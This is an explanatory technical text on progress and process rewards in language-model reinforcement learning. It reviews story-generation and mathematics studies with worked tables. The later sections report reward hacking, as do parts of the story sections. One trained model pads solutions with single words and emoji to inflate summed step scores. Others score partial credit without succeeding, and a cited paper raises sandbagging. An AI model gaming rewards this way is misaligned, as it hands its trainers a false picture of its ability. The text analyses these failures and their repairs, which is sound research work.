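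Stories from the reward-trained model scored higher than the baseline's on two of the nine statements: that the events occur in a plausible order and that the story follows a single plot. On the others, including whether each sentence makes sense next to its neighbours and whether the story is enjoyable, the differences were not statistically significant. The human plots scored higher than both models' stories on most statements. With only five stories per model, one good or bad story could shift the averages considerably, however many people read it.

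The experiment did not test the fluency of generated prose, because people wrote every sentence. Even so, readers gave the reward-trained model's stories lower marks for grammar than they gave the human plots. Both models left the object and the last noun empty more often than the film summaries did, and the translators found it hard to make a proper sentence out of two words.

The goal was also easier to meet than the phrase "falling in love" implies. One translated story includes a death, a visit, a trip to Hawaii and a robbery, then ends with "They adored the party." A program that checks only the verb accepts this ending because "adored" belongs to the right class, even though its object is a party and not a person.

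### The same reward on a model that writes sentences

In *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted to do without the human translators. Earlier attempts to train a second network to turn events into sentences had often lost the event chain's coherence. They blamed the way the clusters work. By their account, after the model writes an event, the training procedure replaces the verb with one closer to the goal but keeps the subject and object. The result can be a combination that no human story contained. Because the sentence-writing network learned from human stories, it handles these unfamiliar combinations badly.

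They therefore applied the reward directly to GPT-2, a pretrained language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, tiny by present standards. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,100 plots of science-fiction stories. This version, which had no reward training, served as the "untuned" baseline. The goals were again verb classes: "admire", and "discover", which includes "find", "guess" and "solve".

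Swapping verbs inside a finished sentence produced nonsense and did not help GPT-2 reach the goal. Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead let the model write candidate sentences and rewarded each according to its verb's cluster. A sentence received the full score if its verb stayed in the current cluster or moved up by one. If the verb skipped further ahead, the score was divided by the number of clusters it had moved. Any other sentence received no reward.

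The score was the same product used in 2018, with the constant set to one divided by the number of verbs. That constant is positive, so the score as printed still can't rise above zero in practice. The printed rules would then give sentences that move away from the goal a reward of zero, the best available. The goal rates rose here too, so the training program probably used positive values.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained this version with PPO and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The share of stories that reached "admire" rose from 17 to 42 percent, and for "discover" it rose from 19 to 33 percent. Both results are still far below the event model's 94 percent.

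The automatic measures showed no loss of quality after reward training. Perplexity was 39.4 for the untuned model and 40.0 and 39.0 for the two reward-trained versions. The share of stories that repeated a four-word sequence fell from about 35 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

Human judges preferred the untuned model on three of four criteria. They read pairs of stories with the same opening and, for each criterion, chose the better story or called a tie. When the goal was "admire", 39 percent preferred the untuned model's grammar and 6 percent the reward-trained model's. For "discover", the figures were 52 and 16 percent. The untuned model also won on whether the events came in a plausible order and whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours. The reward-trained model won only on avoiding repetition.

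The printed samples show why. In the untuned model's story for "admire", somebody is "taken into custody" six times. The reward-trained model avoids that repetition but writes "I kept saying i kept from murdered like an fleas". Garbled text like this rarely repeats itself, so it scores well on a repetition count. Perplexity on human stories measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, which can stay the same while the model's own output gets worse.

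The experiment had no version without the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helped. It does show that a model trained with the penalty can maintain its perplexity and still write stories that readers find worse.

### A separate policy that picks the sentences

In their second system, Alabdulkarim and colleagues froze GPT-2 after its science-fiction training. GPT-2 proposes 25 candidates for the next sentence, and a program discards those without a verb or a complete sentence. A second network picks one of the remaining candidates to add to the story, and the process repeats. Only this second network learns from the reward. It has about 178,000 trainable parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the number in GPT-2.

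This network is a *deep Q-network*. It estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if the story continues with a given sentence. It learns by temporal differences, using the highest estimate at the next step and a discount factor of 0.99.

The network's state is a *knowledge graph*, a list of facts of the form subject, relation, object, rather than the text of the story so far. After every sentence, an extraction program adds any new facts it finds. If Alex captures Blake, the graph gains a link from Alex to Blake, and the link is still there ten sentences later. The graph was meant to give the policy an explicit record of who is in the story and how they relate, without the details of wording.

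This system also keeps the clusters. When the policy is not exploring at random, the training procedure first excludes candidates that do not move to the next cluster. If that excludes every candidate, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

| System | Goal reached, admire / discover | Sentences per successful story | Stories that repeat four words in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 17% / 19% | 15.0 / 15.3 | 36% / 34% |
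| Reward-trained GPT-2 | 42% / 33% | 8.7 / 9.7 | 3% / 5% |
| Frozen GPT-2, policy without graph | 72% / 96% | 4.5 / 4.6 | 23% / 11% |
| Frozen GPT-2, policy with graph | 92% / 98% | 4.8 / 4.7 | 13% / 11% |
| Reward-trained GPT-2, policy with graph | 95% / 99% | 5.1 / 4.4 | 4% / 5% |

A rough calculation suggests caution in treating the goal rates of 92 and 98 percent as evidence that the policy learned to plan. The untuned model reached the goal verb, "admire", in 17 percent of stories of up to 15 sentences, or a chance of about 1.2 percent per sentence. At that rate, at least one of 25 candidate sentences would contain the verb about 26 percent of the time, and the chance of seeing one within 15 rounds is about 99 percent. A rule that involved no learning and simply took the first such sentence would do about as well, and would end the story after about four sentences. The calculation assumes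 that every sentence has the same independent chance of containing the verb, which is surely not quite true, but the policy did have 25 tries per sentence while the untuned model had one.

It is also unclear how much the network adds beyond the clusters, because Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test a version that picks at random among the candidates in the next cluster.

### What the judges preferred

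When stories reach the chosen ending this easily, human judgements are the better evidence. The next table gives the percentages of judges who preferred the first system and the second; the rest called a tie.

| First system against second | Goal | Grammar | Less repetition | Plausible order | Fits neighbouring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2 with graph policy, against untuned GPT-2 alone | admire | 58–13 | 29–26 | 61–19 | 61–19 |
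| | discover | 72–9 | 34–9 | 45–23 | 50–13 |
| Policy with graph, against policy without graph | admire | 29–29 | 35–23 | 39–26 | 45–23 |
| | discover | 34–28 | 25–31 | 31–25 | 28–44 |
| Graph policy with reward-trained GPT-2, against the same with frozen GPT-2 | admire | 25–61 | 26–39 | 10–45 | 10–61 |
| | discover | 13–50 | 13–25 | 16–56 | 16–56 |

The policy with the frozen generator clearly beat GPT-2 on its own. Its large win on grammar is a little surprising, because the same model wrote the sentences in both systems. Part of the win must come from discarding incomplete candidates, and part from length. The judges compared the policy's stories of about five sentences with GPT-2 stories that could run to 16, and longer stories have more room for mistakes. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also chose the openings from those on which every system except untuned GPT-2 had succeeded, which further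 favored the policy.

Their ablation, which removes the knowledge graph, supports the graph less firmly than they conclude. For "admire", the graph raised the goal rate by 20 points, and judges preferred the stories written with it on everything except grammar, which was a draw. For "discover", it added only two points, and more judges found that the sentences fitted together better without it. Each comparison rests on about 32 judgements, since 64 participants judged five pairs each across ten comparisons. The published table's significance marks are unreliable, because every result is marked as statistically significant, including the 29–29 draw.

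The comparison at the bottom of the table is the most useful for judging how reward training affects prose. Both sides use the graph policy and produce stories of about equal length, differing only in whether the sentences come from the frozen GPT-2 or from the version that PPO had trained toward the goal. The PPO version raised the goal rate by one to three points and cut measured repetition by more than half, but the judges preferred the frozen generator on all four criteria, including repetition. Neither story length nor the number of candidates can explain that preference, so it is good evidence that reward training damaged the writing.

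### Five sentences to the ending

The plots in the science-fiction collection average 86 sentences, but the frozen system's successful stories average fewer than five. Alabdulkarim and colleagues think the clusters are the likely cause of the short stories, since they determine how many steps lie between an opening and the goal.

The reward could also have had an influence. A deep Q-network adds up rewards over the remaining steps, and here each reward scores how near the story is to the goal, not how much nearer it has moved. If the scores are positive, the highest total goes to a story that stays close to the goal for as long as possible without reaching it, like the bicycle that rode in circles. If they are negative, as in the printed formula, every sentence lowers the total, so the best plan is to finish at once. Rewarding the change in nearness, under the conditions of the invariance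 theorem, would have removed both incentives.

Some of the stories stop without a real ending. One sample for "admire" adds two sentences to its opening and stops at "Hedgwick believes that Blake will survive." Another stops after "Alex does not believe her and Cameron does not believe her." Generation halts when the goal verb appears, so "believe" evidently counts as a member of the class meant to represent love, even when negated. Alabdulkarim and colleagues noticed that the longer stories drifted off topic even while their verbs kept moving toward the goal.

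### Story rewards since 2025

More recent systems start from models that can follow instructions, so the desired events can go into the prompt. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, the generator receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline with key events and goals for the next part. The reward then depends on how well the generator carries out the outline. Another language model provides this reward, reasoning in writing about why one story is better than another before it gives a verdict.

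If the goal is still an ending that can be checked, the check can be stricter than looking for a verb. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) describes a test that uses a logic program to simulate a story plan and verify that each event could cause the next. Models at the level of GPT-4 produced causally sound plans for small stories. Giving the characters believable intentions and putting them in conflict was harder, and required models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The test only evaluates plans and isn't used for training, but a solver of this kind would be less likely than a verb check to accept a party as a character's lover.

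Some researchers still train the writing model itself. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) trains three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on an AI judge's rating of whether a short story has a proper causal structure. They outperformed supervised fine-tuning and prompting with examples on logic, rationality and completeness. These criteria are close to what the reward encouraged, but they also agreed with a set of blind human preferences. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) applies GRPO to whole chapters with a KL coefficient of 0.01. One judge checks for contradictions with earlier chapters, and another rates quality, including repetition and pacing.

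Other researchers have kept the 2021 design, in which a trained guide steers a fixed writer. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a guide to predict how suspenseful or funny the next passage of a good human story would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. An off-the-shelf model writes six versions of the passage, and the system keeps the one whose measured score is closest to the prediction. The guide's training was supervised and used no reinforcement learning. The method brought the ups and downs of suspense and humour in generated stories 12 to 35 percent closer to those in human stories and largely preserved coherence. Fine-tuning the writer directly on the same stories sometimes matched this improvement but reduced coherence by up to 30 percent. The scores came from a language model and matched the majority judgement of human readers in 83 percent of clear-cut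 cases for suspense and 72 percent for humour.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train the guide. Their guide takes a summary of a novel so far, character descriptions, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model turns the plan into a chapter. The reward depends on the chapter the novelist actually wrote. If the plan lowers the frozen model's perplexity on that chapter, it must have contained something useful about what comes next.

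An improvement of at least 2 percent earns a reward of 1. Smaller improvements earn 0.9 or 0.5, and anything below 0.05 percent earns nothing. Gurung and Lapata call this mild reward shaping. The plan gets its reward only once it is complete, but the smaller rewards serve a similar purpose to scores for individual steps. At the start of training, the plans made the real chapter very slightly less likely on average, and they would almost never have earned a reward reserved for large improvements.

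Gurung and Lapata trained on 22 recent novels and tested on four others. People who work in creative writing compared 20 pairs of chapters for each pair of systems. From their choices, the researchers estimated that a reader would prefer a chapter with a trained plan to one without any plan 76.5 percent of the time, and to one with an untrained plan 64.7 percent of the time. The frozen writer's vocabulary stayed as varied as before, at 33 percent distinct words per chapter. A writer fine-tuned directly on the novels dropped to 24 percent and repeated itself so badly that the researchers cut off the worst loops before showing the chapters to anyone. Larger improvements in perplexity also tended to go with human preference, though the correlation over 60 comparisons was a modest 0.33.

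## Rewarding a better chance of success

A verb score measures how close similar events were to the goal in existing stories, but not how likely this generator is to reach the goal from the current point in the text. A second definition counts a step as progress if it raises the probability that the text will eventually reach the goal. Most research on this definition concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The chance of success is then the share of continuations that end with the right answer.

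### Progress and correctness

The first process reward models scored each step of a solution for correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for scoring progress instead, because a step can be true without helping to solve the problem. Suppose three pens cost £4 and the generator has to find the price of 12. The table lists three possible next steps from a point where its chance of answering correctly is 0.4. The probabilities are invented.

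| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the price of 12 pens." | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Twelve pens are four packs of three." | Yes | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| "Try £20. That buys 15 pens, so it is too much." | The guess is wrong | 0.6 | +0.2 |

A correctness score gives the first two steps equal credit, although the first only restates the question. It may also penalise the wrong guess, even though that guess narrowed down the answer.

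Progress here means the advantage of a step, *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), where *V* is the chance of success and *s* and *s′* are the text before and after the step. Several earlier systems scored a step by *V*(*s′*) alone, which mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the text before it.

The difference matters in *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions at once and repeatedly discards all but the best. Suppose one solution's chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.55 after its latest step, while another's rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by chance of success puts the first solution ahead even though its latest step made it worse, and it is still the better choice if only one can be kept. Adding progress to the score is meant to stop the search from filling up early with variations on a single promising opening.

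### Why the policy's own chances add nothing

The obvious chance of success to measure is that of the policy in training. But a bonus for this kind of progress gives the policy nothing new to learn from. Let *V*<sup>π</sup> be the current policy's chance of success and α the weight of the bonus. REINFORCE with an outcome reward already weights a step, on average, by *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s′*). With the bonus, the weight becomes

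$$V^{\pi}(s')+\alpha\bigl[V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)\bigr]=(1+\alpha)\,V^{\pi}(s')-\alpha\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

The last term depends only on the text before the step, so it is a baseline. A bonus of this kind therefore multiplies the average update by 1 + α without changing its direction, though it can still reduce noise.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that GRPO already extracts some step-level information from outcome rewards. When several texts in a group begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up, as if each shared opening had its own reward equal to the average outcome reward of the texts that begin with it.

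In the ship example, suppose a group contains each of the four texts once, and only "safely home" earns a reward of 1. The group's average reward is 0.25. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the two texts that start with "safely" have advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, which average +0.25. The two that start with "blindly" average −0.25, and these averages equal the true advantages of the two words.

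The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally. It also needs texts in the group to share openings. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, 99.8 percent of groups of six contained shared openings. But a single shared token counts as an opening, so this figure doesn't show how much of a typical text receives step-level credit. After the texts diverge, every token again gets the reward of its own text.

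Sullivan and Koller also describe what they consider a flaw in GRPO. Suppose three of six texts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The texts with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes that opening less likely even though it led to the best text. GRPO also applies this reduction three times, once for each text that contains the opening. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of texts that share it.

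With this change, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 55.8 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for ordinary GRPO. With a KL penalty, the averages were 57.4 and 53.9 percent. A smaller Llama model gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it. The division has a drawback in principle, because an opening no longer counts in proportion to how often the policy writes it, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

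### Measuring progress with a second policy

In the six-text example, the current policy usually wastes the shared opening, but a slightly better writer might not. Drawing three of its known endings at random and keeping the best would score 0.70 on average, against 0.5 for the other texts. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate policy, which they call the *prover*. The weight of a step becomes

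$$V^{\pi}(s')+\alpha\bigl[V^{\mu}(s')-V^{\mu}(s)\bigr]$$

where *V*<sup>μ</sup> is the prover's chance of success if it takes over at that point. A step can now earn credit in a solution that the policy goes on to ruin.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak one fails whatever step it starts from, and an excellent one succeeds even after a useless step. In both cases the step hardly changes the prover's chance of success, so the bonus is close to zero. Setlur and colleagues get provers of adjustable strength by letting a policy make *K* attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the best of *K* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The table applies this formula to a good step, after which one attempt has a 0.20 chance of success, and a poor step, after which the chance is 0.05.

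| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The prover's measure of which steps are good also has to match the policy's reasonably well. In an idealised setting with exact probabilities, Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more among the steps the policy might take, and falls when those advantages conflict with the policy's own. A prover can meet both conditions even if it is worse at the task than the policy it helps to train.

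This bonus is a change in potential, but the guarantee of policy invariance doesn't apply because each step is credited only with its own progress, not the bonuses that follow. A prover that can't finish a good but unfamiliar method will therefore make the policy less likely to use it.

### Training the verifier and testing it

Estimating the prover's chance of success at every step would take many sampled continuations, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict it. They had the prover write a set of complete solutions, then cut each one off after every step, had the prover finish it several times, and recorded the share of correct answers. They fine-tuned a language model on these shares to create the *process advantage verifier*. Collecting more solutions worked better with a small sampling budget, but with a large one it was better to finish each partial solution more times,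 which makes the shares more accurate.

Setlur and colleagues tested Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Beam search with the combined score was over 8 percent more accurate than writing complete solutions and picking the one an outcome reward model rated highest. They give the saving in computation as 1.5 to 5 times in their summary but 5 to 10 times in the section on the experiment. For the 2-billion model, the prover that worked best took the best of four attempts, and taking the best of two or of 32 worked less well. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself.

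In reinforcement learning, the progress bonus raised test accuracy by more than 7 percent over the outcome reward alone and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier process rewards had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percent. The best prover for both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter policy was the original 2-billion model, which both policies soon outperformed.

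The bonus also kept the solutions more varied. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The version with the progress bonus solved more, including some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Rewarding a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in it, produced models that only rephrased the question.

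### Forcing an early answer

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) computes the potential Φ without a trained verifier. The method cuts each solution into eight segments at points where the model is most uncertain about the next token. At each cut, the model is made to stop reasoning and answer within about 16 tokens, several times over, and Φ is the share of correct answers. This adds only about 17 percent overhead to training, but it measures whether the model could answer now, not whether it would succeed if it kept going. A substitution that helps only several lines later may leave the potential unchanged.

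The weight of each segment is the outcome reward plus 0.3 times the shaping term

$$\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)$$

The factor γ falls from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. If a segment raises the potential from 0.3 to 0.6, the shaping term is +0.30 for a very short segment and +0.24 for a long one. For a long segment that leaves the potential unchanged, the term is −0.08 when the potential is 0.8 but only −0.01 when it is 0.1, so the model can still explore while it is stuck. Ai and colleagues call this a reasoning tax. They deliberately give up policy invariance to favour short solutions.

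They prove that every correct text earns more than every incorrect one if the shaping term's weight is below 0.5, because an incorrect text earns at most this weight and a correct one earns at least 1 minus this weight.

For three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO, and solutions were 23 to 32 percent shorter. Lowering the minimum of γ to 0.7 made accuracy collapse, because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

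Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, whose bonus for a segment is the final outcome minus the potential at the segment's start. They argue that a model could "sandbag" by deliberately entering unpromising states to collect larger bonuses when it recovers. The formula as they present it gives no such incentive on average, because the potential at a segment's start depends only on earlier text and therefore acts as another baseline. In their runs, the potential dropped more erratically with the older method, but noisy updates could also explain that.

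### Counting the points of a reference solution

All of these methods estimate the chance of success by sampling, which gives no information if the model never succeeds. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one worked solution per problem. A language model breaks the solution into *reasoning points*, intermediate results that later steps can build on. The measure φ is the number of these points a text has reached so far, and each segment's reward is the increase in φ.

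One of their problems asks how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. The reference solution has four points: Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, Beverly Forest has 8 eagles, Beverly Forest therefore has 8 animals in total, and the final answer is 8. If the first segment of a text establishes the first two points, it earns credit for two of the four. Repeating them later or restating the question earns nothing.

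A generator may also find a shorter route, so Fu and colleagues have a model draw a graph of which points depend on which. A point counts as reached once the text reaches the points that depend on it, so a text that goes straight to the 8 eagles also gets credit for the 4. Reaching the final answer gives full credit for everything. Without this rule, a text that reached the answer by a different method could get less credit than one that followed the reference and failed at the end.

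Another language model, the judge, compares the text with the list of points. It is instructed to accept a point if the stated result matches, even if the reasoning is unsound. To check that this measures progress, Fu and colleagues put increasingly long portions of the reference solution into the prompt and let the policy continue. If it does, the judge's score should rise with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary grading prompt.

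### When partial credit outweighs success

Fu and colleagues state that their reward has the same optimal policies as the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. This is because the increases in φ add up to its final value, which is at its maximum only if the text reaches the goal. A policy that always succeeds therefore earns the maximum, and any policy that sometimes fails earns less.

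The result depends on the assumption. Suppose a model can try two methods on a problem. The quick method gives the right answer half the time and otherwise reaches no points. The careful method always reaches 90 percent of the points and then runs out of tokens. The table shows φ divided by the number of points, so full credit is 1.

| Method | Success rate | Average progress reward | With one outcome reward added | With four outcome rewards added |
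|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Careful | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the progress reward alone, the method that never succeeds wins. If these are the only methods available, it is the optimal policy.

The assumption is mild in theory, because for any problem with a solution that fits the length limit, there is a policy that writes out that solution every time. But a real model has to handle thousands of problems with one set of parameters, and it may never come close to solving them all every time. Until it does, training compares imperfect policies, and the proposition doesn't determine which of those will score higher. Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee, because it preserves the difference in average return between any two policies.

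Fu and colleagues note the cause in a footnote. Their measure behaves like a potential while the text is being generated, but a failed text keeps its potential at the end. Subtracting this final potential would restore the guarantee but stop the method from learning from groups in which every text fails.

Adding the outcome reward makes a reversal less likely. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues add it to every segment, so it counts four times in the total for a four-segment text. The quick method would then need a success rate of only 18 percent to beat the careful one. For the hardest problems, Fu and colleagues appear to have trained on the progress reward alone.

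The rule of full credit is also weaker in practice than in the proof, because the prompt for drawing the graph includes an instruction not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant. A correct answer reached by an unexpected route can therefore earn less than full credit.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They write that if the length limit is too short for any complete solution, the best behaviour is to maximise partial progress. They apply their proposition only to generous length limits and say that their own experiments on real mathematics problems fall outside that range.

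### Signal and noise on long tasks

The main argument for the method is a theorem about noise. It concerns the ratio of the average update to its spread across samples, which must be large enough for training to find the right direction. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this ratio. Suppose a task has *n* points, and the policy reaches each point with probability *p* once it has reached the others that point depends on.

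| Reward | Ratio grows or shrinks like | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | *p*<sup>*n*/2</sup> | Grow exponentially with *n* |
| Share of points, one score for the whole text | 1/√*n* | Grow in proportion to *n* |
| Points credited to their own turn, in a strict sequence | Constant | Stay the same |
| Points credited to their own turn, all independent | √*n* | Shrink |

In the first row, only a fraction *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of texts receive any reward, so the average update shrinks like *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, while its spread shrinks only like *p*<sup>*n*/2</sup>. If *p* is 0.5, going from 10 to 20 points multiplies the number of samples needed by about 1,000 with an outcome reward and by two with a single score for partial credit. Crediting each turn separately helps further because success at one point no longer adds noise to the updates for the others. The least favourable case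 is a long chain that leads to many points at once, where the ratio of the average update to its spread also falls like 1/√*n* for separate turns.

Each ratio describes how clearly the samples show the gradient of its own reward. If partial credit favours a different method from the one success favours, a clearer partial-credit gradient only makes the policy learn the wrong method sooner.

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on two artificial tasks. One is a set of independent arithmetic puzzles, and the other is a series of operations on a grid of numbers, where each operation depends on the result of the previous one. In both tasks, the advantage over outcome rewards grew with the number of steps, and it grew faster for the independent puzzles, as the theorem predicts.

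A third test used generated word problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations. Here a judge model had to identify the points, and the program cut each solution into four equal chunks. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.7 billion parameters after the same amount of training.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
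| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Outcome and correctness of each chunk | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Outcome and points, one score per text | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Outcome and points, one score per chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding progress worked better than rewarding correctness at every length, and adding a correctness score to the outcome reward was worse than using the outcome alone. On the easiest problems, though, scoring each chunk did slightly worse than the outcome reward. Without the outcome reward, the success rate on the longest problems fell from 19.1 to 6.3 percent, lower than with training on outcomes alone. Fu and colleagues say the outcome reward teaches the model to format its answer and finish within the limit.

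### Results on hard mathematics

For the hardest test, Fu and colleagues chose 382 problems that the starting model had failed in all of 16 attempts. They trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tested with a limit four times as high. GRPO with an outcome reward stayed at the initial success rate of 0.4 percent. Point matching reached 3.5 percent, and the best competing method, which puts the beginning of a reference solution into some of the training prompts, reached 1.2 percent. With eight attempts per problem, the three methods reached 2.3, 14.8 and 6.3 percent respectively.

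Giving credit only for points reached in the same order as in the reference solution lowered the success rate to 0.04 percent, so the gain doesn't come from imitating that solution step by step. The evidence for the dependency graph is mixed. Leaving it out reduced success from 3.5 to 2.1 percent in this experiment, but with a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the version without it did slightly better on single attempts, at 4.1 percent against 3.9.

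The benefit was smaller where the model already had some success. After training on a broader set of problems, the model trained with point matching solved 25.8 percent of the training problems, compared with 20.3 percent for the one trained with GRPO. The results were closer on new problems. Point matching did better on the 2025 HMMT competition, with 37.9 percent against 35.4 for GRPO, but worse on the 2025 AIME, with 53.5 percent against 56.0.

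### Near misses

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) examines what models can learn from graded rewards on much simpler tasks. In one, a model had to produce a particular film quotation of 68 characters without punctuation. The sparse reward required the exact text. The dense reward depended on the *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation. Both rewards were given only at the end of the output, so the dense reward gave partial credit but did not score individual steps.

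A model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the quotation 0.5 percent of the time before training. The sparse reward raised this to 10 percent and the dense reward to 49 percent. Clay and colleagues also tested a version they had first fine-tuned on the quotation, which started at 14 percent. The sparse reward worked better for this version, raising the rate to 98.7 percent, while the dense reward produced fewer exact matches.

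The way edit distance is calculated may explain this. The target contains "youre" without an apostrophe, so a model that writes "you're" earns 0.986 under the dense reward and nothing under the sparse one. Once the output is nearly right, fixing the last character barely increases the dense reward.

The second task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME. A judge model awarded partial credit for five milestones in the solution, and the correct answer, 117, earned a reward of 1. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained began with a success rate of 3.9 percent, which rose to 10.2 percent with the sparse reward and 92.2 percent with the dense one. Because training and testing used the same problem, the result shows that partial credit can make a rare solution common, but not that the model became better at mathematics in general.

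Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Their results support this for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour the model never shows. Every model that started with a success rate of zero on either task was still at zero after training with dense rewards.

They also had to choose the sizes of the partial rewards carefully. If every milestone earned equal credit, a model might stop after the first three, because continuing would risk more than it could gain. They therefore made later milestones worth more, from 0.05 for the first to 0.25 for the last. The five milestones were worth 0.6 in total. The answer 118, which results from overlooking one duplicate, was also worth 0.6.

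The dense reward can still fail. Clay and colleagues used it on a version of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. The model's average score rose steadily to about 0.6, the most it could earn without answering correctly, but its success rate stayed at zero.

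## How progress rewards are exploited

A process reward model typically scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1. If the trainer adds up these scores, every extra step increases the return, however little it contributes. Five sound steps at 0.95 each total 4.75, while fifty empty steps at 0.2 each total 10. The individual scores are reasonable, since every empty step scores far below every sound one, and the worse solution gets the higher return only because the trainer adds them up.

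An outcome reward doesn't necessarily correct this. If a right answer is worth 5, the sound solution earns 9.75, which is still less than fifty empty steps earn without an answer. A generator can also collect both rewards by solving the problem and then padding the solution.

### Single words and emoji

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that training can lead to this. They used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 on each step's score and 5 on a correct answer. One problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model's solution opens with "Understand pattern." and "Find known numbers.", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps are single words, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the return reached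 146. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

Accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 25 to 11 percent after one pass through the training data, while training on correctness alone raised it to 31 percent. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 did not prevent the drop.

The process reward model gives empty steps high scores partly because of how its training data was labeled. Gao and colleagues had a larger model finish each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it passes this test. A reward based on the change in the chance of success would give the same step about zero.

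### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r^{\text{Clip}}_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Here *r*<sub>k</sub> is the score of step *k*. With a threshold of 0.9, the five sound steps earn 0 and the fifty empty steps earn −0.7 each, or −35 in total. An extra step can never raise the total.

*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. In a solution with *K* steps, the rewards are

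$$r^{\text{Delta}}_k=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

The final step gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. Suppose the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Their Delta rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. Added up from the first step onward, these make 0.9; from the second step, 0.6; and from the third, 0.8. The general sum works the same way:

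$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_k$$

Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score plus the correctness of the final answer, however many steps follow.

The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples at random. Training lasted five passes through the data, but the two rows marked with a pass number come from earlier or later points in runs that collapsed.

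| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed step scores (pass 1) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With normalised step scores (pass 5) | 12.36% | 12.84% |
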